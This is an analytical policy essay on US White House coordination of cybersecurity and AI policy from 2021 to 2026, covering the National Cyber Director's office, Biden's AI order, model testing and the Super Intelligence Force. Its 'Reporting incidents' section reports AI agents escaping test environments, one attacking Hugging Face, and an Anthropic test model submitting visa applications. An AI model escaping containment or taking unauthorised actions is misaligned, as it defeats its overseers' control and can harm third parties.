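### The 2023 strategy

Inglis resigned in February 2023, and Biden published the National Cybersecurity Strategy two weeks later. It had five parts and 27 objectives. Its central argument was that responsibility for security should move from individuals and small organisations to software makers and other large companies, partly through regulation.

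The law had moved the job of coordinating the strategy's implementation from the NSC staff to the new office. In July 2023 the office published a plan with 69 initiatives, each with a lead agency and a deadline. By the office's own count in May 2024, agencies had completed 33 of the 36 initiatives due by then. A second version of the plan added 31 more, for a total of 100.

The 92 per cent completion rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of the initiatives were to publish a document or start a process. GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) checked the strategy and plan against six features that a national strategy should have. They fully met four, including clear responsibilities for each agency, but fell short on measuring results and estimating costs.

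The office's staff told GAO that measuring outcomes was not yet realistic. GAO replied that the Treasury already collected figures on ransomware, with incidents worth about $886 million reported for 2021, so the office could at least check whether that number was falling. The office accepted the recommendation on measuring outcomes but rejected the one on costs, because it thought estimating the cost of the whole strategy was unrealistic. GAO answered that it only wanted estimates for the expensive parts. GAO seems right on both points. Agencies may finish a plan on time without making any network safer, and an office that reviews budgets should know roughly what its own plan costs. GAO was still pressing the office about performance measures in 2025.

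### A budget or a rule that changed

Starting in 2022, the office and OMB sent agencies a joint memorandum each summer on cybersecurity priorities for the coming budget. Their staff then reviewed what agencies submitted. There is no public example of an agency changing a request because the director objected. Such cases may exist, since budget talks are confidential, but there is little evidence beyond the text of the law that budget review gives the director power.

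Internet routing provides better evidence. Networks announce which internet addresses they can reach, and other networks mostly accept these announcements on trust, so a false one can divert traffic. The owner of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Federal agencies had fallen behind private companies in publishing these records, partly because they first needed a contract with the registry that manages North American addresses, and many had never signed one.

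The office took up the problem under the 2023 strategy. It worked with the Commerce Department, which published signed records for some of its addresses in May 2024 and gave other agencies an example. In September 2024, the office expected agencies' contracts to cover more than 60 per cent of the government's announced addresses by the end of the year.

This is a small but quite good example of steering. The work can be traced to the office, agencies did something they had put off for years, and their networks changed. No president was likely to take a personal interest in registry contracts. The main weakness is that the 60 per cent figure was a forecast.

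Hiring is a second candidate. In April 2024 the office and the government's personnel agency announced that federal information technology jobs would go to people who could show the right skills, with less weight on degrees. The Trump administration kept the idea. But Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, found that the administration had no consistent model for applying it, while a hiring freeze and job cuts limited how many people agencies could recruit.

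The office did worst on conflicting regulations, where companies most wanted its help. A bank or power company may have to report the same attack to several regulators in different formats. The office collected complaints in 2023 and supported a Senate bill that would have brought independent regulators into a common system, but Congress did not pass it. John Koskinen had persuaded independent regulators to join his Y2K council by asking them, but joining did not require them to give up their own rules.

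### Vacancies

| Period | Head of the office | Months |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2021 | Nobody confirmed | 6 |
| July 2021 to February 2023 | Chris Inglis | 19 |
| February to December 2023 | Acting directors, mainly Kemba Walden | 10 |
| December 2023 to January 2025 | Harry Coker | 13 |
| January to August 2025 | Nobody confirmed | 6 |
| August 2025 to November 2026 | Sean Cairncross | 15 |

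The office has had a confirmed director for about two-thirds of its existence. Biden was more responsible than the Senate for the long gap in 2023, because he took more than five months to nominate Coker. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) called the vacancy a challenge to carrying out the strategy.

The gap did less damage than might be expected because Walden had been Inglis's deputy and the staff stayed. They published the implementation plan two weeks after GAO's warning. An acting director can run a process that is already under way, but has a harder time winning an argument with a cabinet secretary because everyone expects the acting director to leave.

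Coker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency and the CIA, mostly continued the plan he inherited. As he left in January 2025, he said the office still relied more on informal authority than on legal power. It could not convene agencies on its own authority or direct their budgets, and it had no mandate to reconcile their regulations. His description matches the statute, though he had an interest in a stronger office.

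The 2025 vacancy came at a worse time. The new administration proposed cutting the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third. CISA defends civilian government networks, and the director depends on it more than on any other agency to get things done. For the first half of the year there was no confirmed director to argue against the cuts, though one might have failed to prevent them.

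### The office under Cairncross

Trump chose Cairncross in February 2025, three weeks after returning to office, and the Senate confirmed him on August 2. Cairncross had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and had run a federal foreign aid agency. He had no technical background, but he had Trump's trust, which Inglis and Coker could not have gained through their careers in intelligence.

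His office oversaw the writing of a new national cyber strategy, which Trump released in March 2026. In it, the administration promised to defeat attackers before they got into American networks, keep a lead in AI and modernise federal systems. Matishak (2026) noted in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that the strategy was seven pages long. Biden's was more than 30. A document that short can set a direction, but it contains much less that can be checked than a plan with 100 numbered initiatives.

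The office also ran programmes itself, which is unusual for a coordinating body. It started one to help water utilities in Texas after attacks on water systems, and a six-month trial in South Carolina that connects rural hospitals with companies and state agencies. Both are worthwhile but tiny compared with the problem. In 2023, Biden's Environmental Protection Agency tried to require states to check the cybersecurity of their water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states sued. Offering help to willing utilities avoids that dispute, although the least secure utilities may be the least likely to volunteer.

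Cairncross also wanted companies to do more against criminals. Geller (2026), in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, reported his argument that all Americans would benefit if businesses helped the government deter cybercrime. The day before, Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reported Cairncross's advice that chief executives monitor how their companies used AI in essential services.

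AI took up more of the office's time as models got better at finding flaws in software. Cairncross helped shape Trump's June 2026 order on testing new models. Axios reported that he held technical meetings with the leaders of the AI company Anthropic that summer, after Commerce Department export controls had in effect taken the company's models offline. The statute covers emerging technology that could strengthen or weaken the country's cybersecurity, which gives the director a reason to be involved.

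Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, and other senior staff departed after Trump signed the AI order (Otto 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*). Nothing suggests that Lind favoured OpenAI while in government. Still, an office that helps decide how the government tests AI models is exposed to capture if its few experts can expect their next jobs to come from the companies that make those models.

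### Did the NSC cuts help?

In 2025, a smaller NSC staff seemed likely to leave cyber policy to the cyber director. Trump did not give anyone Neuberger's old rank, and a more junior official handled cyber policy on the NSC staff. Cairncross therefore had no rival of equal standing there, and his office led the new strategy.

The cuts gave him no new powers, though. In October 2025 Ma and Montgomery, whose project continues the Solarium Commission's work, called the office a "permanent fixture" with 85 staff that was good at bringing agencies together but could not enforce decisions. They asked Trump for an executive order giving it formal authority to convene civilian agencies, review their cyber budgets and lead the work on conflicting rules. (Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether the office was a good idea. That makes his criticism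 more persuasive than his praise.)

A weak NSC can even hurt a small office. A director who disagreed with the Pentagon could once have forced a decision in the NSC's committees of deputies and cabinet members. Without those committees, the director needs influence with the president, which Cairncross lost.

Accounts of Cairncross's departure differ. Axios described an amicable exit in November 2026, saying that he did not want to serve two more years and that the timing would let the Senate confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported that he had fallen out of favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. Matishak cited reports that Trump's aide Stephen Miller had pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials. These accounts could all be partly true,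 since a director who has lost an internal fight may well choose a convenient moment to leave. If Geller is right, the office gained influence over AI mainly through Cairncross's standing with Trump, and lost that influence when he left.

### November 2026

Cairncross left during a run of outages that had hit Microsoft, the National Security Agency and the country's air traffic. By law, the director prepares the government's joint response to serious cyberattacks. These outages were apparently not attacks, but someone had to establish that. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was prominent among the officials who told the public they were not. Part of the confusion over roles predates the administration, because the presidential directive that divides up responsibility for responding to cyber incidents dates from 2016, before the office existed. Ma and Montgomery wanted the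 director to lead a rewrite of it.

On November 19 Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the office. Unlike Cairncross, she had spent her career in cybersecurity, including as head of information security at Unilever and Estée Lauder. The White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026) called her a "battle-tested cyber leader".

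Four days later the arrangement changed. Matishak (2026) reported in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent job and that Clayton would run the office until the Senate confirmed her. The likely reason is that federal law generally bars the nominee for a post from also holding it in an acting capacity.

Clayton also chairs the administration's senior group on AI, so this was his third assignment (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). He can get the office's papers to Trump more easily than most acting directors could, but he also heads one of the agencies the office is supposed to coordinate. In 2025, under Clayton's predecessor, the intelligence director's office closed its own centre for combining information on cyber threats, which had briefed infrastructure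 companies every month. A full-time cyber director might want to contest that closure, but Clayton would be contesting a decision made by his own agency.

### Why it stayed open

The office has so far stayed active under a Democratic and a Republican president, though that is only one change of party. Its statute cannot fully explain this, because the pandemic office also had one, and Trump let that office empty out within weeks of choosing a cyber director.

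Unlike the pandemic director, the National Cyber Director needs Senate confirmation. A vacancy in a Senate-confirmed post attracts attention, and senators who had helped create this post wanted it filled. But OSTP's director also needs confirmation, and Trump left that post empty for almost two years in his first term. Confirmation has also caused delays for the cyber director's office, and the Senate may be less friendly to Davies after January.

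Politics probably mattered more. Republicans were angry about the government's handling of Covid-19, whereas both parties wanted protection from Chinese hackers, and new attacks sustained their concern. The office also had its own money and a staff large enough to keep working without a director, which the space council's statute never provided.

The director's budget reviews had little publicly visible effect. Ma and Montgomery judged that 35 per cent of the Solarium Commission's original recommendations were fully in place in October 2025, down from 48 per cent a year earlier. This was the first substantial reversal they had recorded. Cuts to agencies' money and staff accounted for a large part of it, although the director's office had the right to review those agencies' budgets throughout.

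## Coordinating AI from the White House, 2023 to 2026

The National Cyber Director took a leading role in AI policy only in 2026. Before then, Joe Biden had coordinated AI policy through a long executive order and a council to oversee it, and Donald Trump had replaced both with a part-time adviser. Trump issued an AI security order in June 2026, after AI models became good at breaking into computers, and added a task force that October. Congress created none of these arrangements.

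### The October 2023 order

Biden's order, signed on October 30, 2023, gave agencies more than 100 tasks, most due within a set number of days of the signing. It also set up the White House AI Council to keep the agencies on schedule. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired the council. Its more than two dozen members included most of the cabinet, the directors of OMB and OSTP, and the national security adviser. The order gave the council no budget and no power to overrule anyone, but a department that fell behind would have to explain the delay to Reed, one of the president's closest aides.

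The most forceful task went to the Commerce Department. It had 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law written for wartime industry, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report how they protected such a model from theft and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

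Commerce began demanding the reports early in 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting. It had never collected this information before, so the order changed what the department did. The council deserves less credit, because the order that created it already contained the task. Reed's team had helped write the order, so the White House did steer the department.

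In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year on schedule. GAO had independently confirmed 13 management and staffing tasks, so most of the count relies on the administration's own reporting. Many of the tasks also involved publishing guidance or writing a report, which an agency can do on time without changing much else.

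### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which also ended the AI Council. Three days later he told his advisers to find and undo anything agencies had done under the order that might hold back American AI.

| Task in the 2023 order | Result by January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | Commerce had demanded reports and proposed a permanent rule | Lapsed, with the rule unfinished |
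| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | OMB had issued rules, and agencies had appointed chief AI officers | OMB rewrote the rules in April 2025 but kept the officers, and extra checks on high-impact uses |
| Shared computing for researchers | The National Science Foundation was running a pilot | Continued |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | OSTP had issued a framework | OSTP replaced it with a stricter policy in November 2026 |

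The reporting requirement was the only one of these four that put a legal duty on AI developers, and the only one that disappeared. Commerce might have saved it by finishing the rule, since a new administration needs a formal process to repeal a finished rule. But Commerce took ten months just to propose it, and the election came eight weeks later.

The government's testing of AI models survived the revocation of Biden's order somewhat by accident. The order never mentions the AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced two days after Biden signed the order. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST, so it did not depend on the order. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

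CAISI tests whether models have abilities that matter to national security, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements. It also evaluates foreign models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI cannot demand access to a model or delay its release, which probably helped it survive under an administration that disliked regulation.

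### David Sacks

In December 2024 Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for his campaign, as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, formally a special adviser. No statute established the role, and Sacks had no legal authority over any agency, but Trump listened to him and he took part in drafting policy. Trump's January 2025 order made Sacks one of three officials responsible for an AI action plan, along with the science adviser and the national security adviser.

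Sacks was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who expect to work for the government no more than 130 days in a year. They can keep an outside job, and Sacks stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked whether he had gone over the limit.

The bigger dispute was about his investments. Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, and the White House counsel gave him ethics waivers covering cryptocurrency and AI. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. Sacks and his spokeswoman denied any conflict and said he had followed the ethics rules.

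The count is less damning than it sounds, because almost every software company now has some connection to AI, and venture stakes are hard to sell quickly. It also does not show that Sacks changed any decision to help a company he partly owned. But he was advising the president on nearly every question that affected the industry while keeping a financial interest in it. Eric Schmidt's money had raised a similar worry at OSTP, but Sacks was coordinating the policy himself.

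The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio. The plan recommended more than 90 actions to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and spread American technology abroad. It supported safety testing more than Sacks's public remarks might have suggested. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, with other agencies that had relevant expertise. But unlike Biden's order, the plan contained almost no tasks with deadlines, so it is much harder to count what agencies did because of it.

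The fight over state AI laws is better evidence that Sacks steered an agency. He wanted the federal government to override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order giving the attorney general 30 days to set up a unit to challenge state AI laws in court, in consultation with Sacks among others. The Justice Department created the unit in January 2026. This was new work for the department, and Sacks had pushed the issue publicly for months. But Trump had his own reasons for wanting to override state laws, and large AI companies had lobbied for the same thing.

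Sacks later left the czar's job but kept his influence. By June 2026 he was co-chair of PCAST, the president's panel of outside science advisers, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. He had also reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version of that month's order on AI security. His influence had always come from knowing Trump, so losing the title may not have reduced it much.

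### The June 2026 order

The push for that order began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On the day of the announcement, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called in the chief executives of the largest banks. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the heads of AI companies about security. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, joined the White House's meetings with Anthropic.

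Six months earlier, the Treasury had hardly been involved in AI policy. It became a leader because banks were an obvious target and Bessent acted before anyone had assigned him the job.

Horizon reports that the National Cyber Director's office led much of the drafting, while the NSC's cyber staff were not central to it. Wiles reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach. The order that Trump signed in early June, described in SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*, asks leading developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. It also divided several jobs among agencies:

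- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which defends civilian government networks, would develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
- The NSA's director would use the results to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models".
- The Treasury would run a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services could find flaws in software, confirm them and decide which to fix first.
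- CISA would order civilian agencies to strengthen their defences and help others get AI tools for the purpose.

Trump also signed a national security memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

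The division of labour had two weaknesses. CISA was a poor choice for so much urgent work because it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The order also gave Commerce almost nothing to do, although CAISI already had agreements with developers and staff who knew how to test models. NIST would only be consulted on the benchmark and the voluntary framework. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency, rather than an intelligence agency, should do the evaluations.

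### Previews in the Commerce Department

Later in June, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. It had previously applied such controls only to chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic's models went offline as a result of the new restriction. Neither the June order nor the memorandum had mentioned export controls.

The administration finished the framework for voluntary previews over the summer. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported from unnamed sources that by October Commerce was managing the reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, most recently, Google. CAISI, the department's testing centre, is the natural place for this work. The NSA still has knowledge of cyberweapons that CAISI lacks, so the reviews presumably depend on cooperation between the two.

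It is unclear who persuaded the White House to give Commerce the larger role. Curi credits Bessent and Wiles with encouraging the reviews behind the scenes. Bessent's part is surprising because cabinet secretaries usually fight to keep a new responsibility, and his own department had helped lead the framework in June.

This is a fairly good case of steering. The White House asked for pre-release access, agencies built a process for it, and companies used the process for their best models. The main doubt is how much of this was new, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been letting the same centre test models since 2024. Curi also mentions no release that a review delayed or changed. A review that doesn't change the developer's plans hasn't restrained it, though it may still give the government useful warning.

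The companies may not have felt entirely free to refuse. A developer that had just seen Commerce use export controls against a competitor had a strong reason to cooperate with the department's voluntary reviews. If so, companies cooperated partly because of export control powers that have nothing to do with testing. Congress gave Commerce those powers in a 2018 law, and no White House adviser could have used them alone.

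### An accord and a new name

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, blamed the companies as well as Washington for letting AI grow "with no serious effort to control it".

Trump then briefly took a tougher tone and talked of using the Justice Department to watch the industry closely. A week later, on September 29, he hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier AI. The accord also encouraged them to meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

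The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

The same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. The order directed agencies not to acknowledge the old term. By mid-October, at least some officials were already writing to "SI companies." Trump created a coordinating body separately, five days after signing the order.

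### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, 2026, a day after the Wall Street Journal published an interview with the force's leader. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force would coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and it would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of essential services and AI companies. It reports to Trump and Wiles.

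All four leaders already had demanding jobs:

| Leader | Main job | Connection to the force's work |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Leads the working group on the companies' accord |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Building a system for companies to report incidents |
| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries |
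| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |

Clayton had been intelligence director only since August. He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knew more about regulating companies than most intelligence chiefs.

The members also include Vance, Bessent, Wiles and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026). Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, are outside advisers. The reported list does not include the commerce secretary. If the list is complete, the omission is odd, because Commerce runs the model reviews and export controls, the two tools that have mattered most to AI developers in 2026.

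The force has a weaker legal basis than almost any other body that a president has asked to coordinate technology. It has no statute or budget. An executive order set out the membership and duties of Biden's AI Council, whereas Trump could dissolve the force with another post. Its leaders will presumably have to draw staff from their own agencies, so Pentagon staff would build the reporting system and intelligence officials would support the chairman.

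The force has some of the strongest access to the president of any of these bodies. It reports to the chief of staff, who is also a member, and its other members include the vice president and two of the most powerful cabinet secretaries. The space council under George H. W. Bush had a similar advantage through Vice President Quayle, but it could not make the Pentagon do much. Because Michael is one of the force's leaders, it may have a better chance of getting the Pentagon to act, or the Pentagon may be able to control what the force asks of it.

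### The charter and the first meeting

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, which ends on February 12, 2027. Under the charter, the force must review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. It must then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Reuters' summary of the Journal's report. That phrase seems to rule out asking Congress for new powers, although Trump could still do so after he reads the recommendations.

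At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. It would cover three areas:

1. cybersecurity and the protection of essential services
2. biosecurity, and other uses of AI that can be both beneficial and dangerous
3. "model control and accountability"

The last of these is the closest to frontier AI safety as researchers usually understand it, because it concerns whether developers can control their own systems and who is responsible if they cannot. But PCAST is an odd choice to assess it. Sacks co-chairs the panel, and its members include Marc Andreessen, a prominent investor in AI companies, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which signed the accord and sells the chips that frontier models run on. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen's firm. These people know the industry well, but a report from them would persuade few sceptics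 if it found little need for new rules.

Clayton said on television that the meeting had been "very good" and had built on the accord. The White House said the members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### Reporting incidents

The task force's most practical work concerns AI systems that do things their developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed several more escapes. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some of these disclosures came weeks or months late, and some came only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents.

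According to Stan, the four leaders warned AI companies in the week of their first meeting that late notice, weak fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael took charge of building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

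The members met again on November 12. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The group also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The same fear held companies back from cooperating with Koskinen's Y2K council until Congress passed a law to protect what they disclosed. The force has no such law for AI incidents. The closest equivalent is a 2015 law that companies rely on when they share information about digital threats, which protects monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. As of mid-November, it was due to expire in December.

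Ferguson's presence makes the problem worse. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their testing environments. Stan reported in October that formal demands for information would follow within weeks. So the companies are supposed to promptly tell the force about the kind of incident that one of its leaders is investigating. Before approving a report, a company's lawyers would want to know whether Ferguson could use it against the company.

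One argument for including him is that an agency with legal powers can ask for documents and punish deception. A warning that failures "will not be tolerated" also means more when one of its signers can open an investigation. But the two jobs need a clear boundary, such as a promise that the FTC will not use a prompt and honest report as evidence. Aviation regulators offer something similar to pilots who report their own mistakes. The force had not announced such a boundary by early December.

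### The factions inside the force

Curi describes the force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Clayton's job is to bring the two groups together, as he is supposed to do with the intelligence agencies.

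Michael, who is wary of regulation, is designing the reporting standards, so his faction will write the first draft of the force's most concrete product. Wiles, who has favoured oversight, will review it before Trump sees it. On other councils, officials who controlled the drafting often did better than those who only commented, but Wiles, as chief of staff, is a much stronger reviewer than most.

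Kupor plays down the division. He told Curi that people have different views but that there is "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. They may agree on that goal, but they disagree about whether safety rules help or hurt in reaching it, and both sides can cite statements by Trump.

The force also lost one of its working members almost at once when Cairncross, who ran the accord working group with Clayton, left the government in November. Clayton is also filling in as cyber director, so he now holds both of the posts that were supposed to lead the group. The Senate may not confirm Davies before the force's term ends in February.

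### What it had changed by December 2026

The warning to companies, the request to PCAST and the work on reporting standards are the only decisions that can be traced to the force in its first two months. The companies' accord and the model reviews came before it, so it should not get credit for either.

No agency is known to have changed course because of the force. The closest candidate is Michael's office at the Pentagon, which is writing incident standards for civilian companies, work that a defence department would not normally do. Its officials may well have wanted to do it anyway. None of the force's work had reached a budget or a binding rule, and the reporting system showed no sign of working yet.

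On the three tests, the force had made traceable decisions but had not been shown to steer the agencies. It is too early to call the force a failure. Four months after Clinton created the Y2K council, a House subcommittee chairman still gave the government an F. Kennedy's 1961 space review recommended a Moon landing in under three weeks, but he had asked a narrow question and was impatient for the answer. The force has a broad question, and Trump's impatience seems mostly about staying ahead of China.

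The force is also temporary, like the Y2K council, but the Y2K problem was going to end on a known date, while AI models will be more capable in February than they were in October. If the force closes after submitting its recommendations, someone else will have to make sure agencies carry them out, and no one has that job.

### Flexible rules or none

The administration's best argument is that it does not yet know what to regulate. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it that have unintended consequences. He suggested that the force might end up dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials also believe that securities law backs up outside audits and reports to company boards, since a listed company that misleads investors about its safety record can face serious penalties.

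Experience partly supports him. Nvidia soon designed a chip that got around the thresholds in the 2022 export controls. The threshold in Biden's AI order measured the computing power used to train a model, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Writing numbers like these into a statute would have been a mistake.

But Commerce was able to fix the chip rule a year later because Congress had given it a broad power and left the details to the department, so a law can be flexible too. Kupor's argument works well against rigid rules but less well against a law that lets an agency demand incident reports or inspect a model, and adjust the terms as it learns. The securities argument is also limited, because securities law protects investors, who may not mind a risk that falls mostly on other people, and the argument is weaker for companies without public shareholders.

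Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, takes self-regulation more seriously than most critics do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he expects Clayton to let the six companies set up an organisation to write their own safety standards. While at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises stockbrokers.

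Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it. He thinks they would focus on a few questions, such as whether a model can improve itself or help make a weapon, and might neglect leaks of classified or personal information. The brokers' organisation has thousands of members and public representatives on its board, whereas the AI group would start with six members. He would add companies that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups to the AI group, and let them take their objections to a government overseer.

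The accord lacks the legal backing of the brokers' organisation. The law generally requires stockbrokers who deal with the public to join that organisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Microsoft and Amazon could decline to sign the accord and carry on as before. Clayton could copy the organisation's structure without Congress, but he could not make membership compulsory.

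Other critics think companies have already had their chance to regulate themselves. Their strongest evidence is that several companies disclosed the summer's escapes late, when they could have reported them promptly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. All three had signed the accord barely two months earlier, either directly or through a parent company, and were now asking for more than it contains.

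Sacks called a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies want rules to protect their position and keep out new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since rich companies can meet expensive requirements more easily. But the requirements may still be needed, and the suspicion applies at least as well to standards the companies would write for themselves.

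## What separates the bodies that steered from those that did not

Neither Trump's Super Intelligence Force nor the space council is currently known to be steering any agency. The Force has close access to the president but no statutory basis, and the council, which is established in statute, is inactive.

The table lists the eight cases. "Active" means the years when a body had staff or met. The decision listed for each body is the clearest one traceable to it, whether or not it passes all three tests for steering.

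| Body | Legal basis | Chair or head | Staff | Budget lever | Clearest traceable decision | Active | End or current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First space council | 1958 statute, amended 1961 | President, then vice president | One in early 1961, then a small team | None | Moon landing review, 1961 | 1961–73 | Abolished by Nixon |
| Second space council | 1988 statute, 1989 order | Vice president | At most seven by law | Budget director was a member | Landsat funding, 1989 | 1989–93 | Left without staff by Clinton |
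| Third space council | Same statute, orders of 2017 and 2021 | Vice president | Small team | Advice to OMB, from 2021 | Space traffic services to Commerce, 2018 | 2017–25 | Dormant, statute still in force |
| OSTP and its interagency council | 1976 statute, 1993 order | Science adviser in practice | 19 to 36 posts, plus lent staff | Advice to OMB | Civilian GPS policy, 1996 | 1976 to now | Active |
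| NSC staff | 1947 statute | National security adviser | 222 policy staff at the peak, under 50 in June 2025 | None of its own | Chip export controls, 2022 | 1947 to now | Active, partly rebuilt |
| Y2K council | 1998 order | Assistant to the President | Small team, plus lent staff | OMB controlled emergency funds | Information-sharing law, 1998 | 1998–2000 | Closed when the job ended |
| National Cyber Director | 2021 statute | Senate-confirmed director | 85 in October 2025 | Reviews requests, cannot change them | Internet routing contracts, 2024 | 2021 to now | Active under an acting head |
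| AI Council, AI czar and Super Intelligence Force | 2023 order, then personal appointments | Reed, Sacks, Clayton | No known permanent staff | None | Reports on the largest models, 2024 | 2023 to now, with gaps | Force due to finish in February 2027 |

The GPS policy and the chip controls are the strongest evidence of steering, because each made a department give up an established practice. The routing contracts did something similar on a much smaller scale. The Moon review and the AI reports are weaker evidence for the bodies listed with them, since Johnson ran the review largely by himself and the AI reports came from the same order that created the AI Council.

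### How often a space council had staff

The first space council had staff for almost 12 years, from the spring of 1961 until January 1969 and from June 1969 until the middle of 1973. The second had staff for about four years, and the third for about seven and a half, from July 2017 to January 2025. Together, the councils had staff for roughly 23 of the 68 years since Congress created the first one in July 1958, or 34 per cent.

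A space council existed in law for much longer. The first lasted 15 years, and the second has existed in law for almost 38, since its statute took effect on February 1, 1989, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2471*. The total is 53 years, or 77 per cent of the period. For more than half of those 53 years, the council had no staff.

In 2016, The Space Review gave a figure of 19 years out of 58, but it included Eisenhower's presidency, when the council had only a borrowed acting secretary. The end date of January 2025 is approximate, because a few people may have stayed on after Trump stopped using the council. Extending the count to that December, when he revoked Biden's order, would raise the share to 35 per cent.

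### Presidential interest

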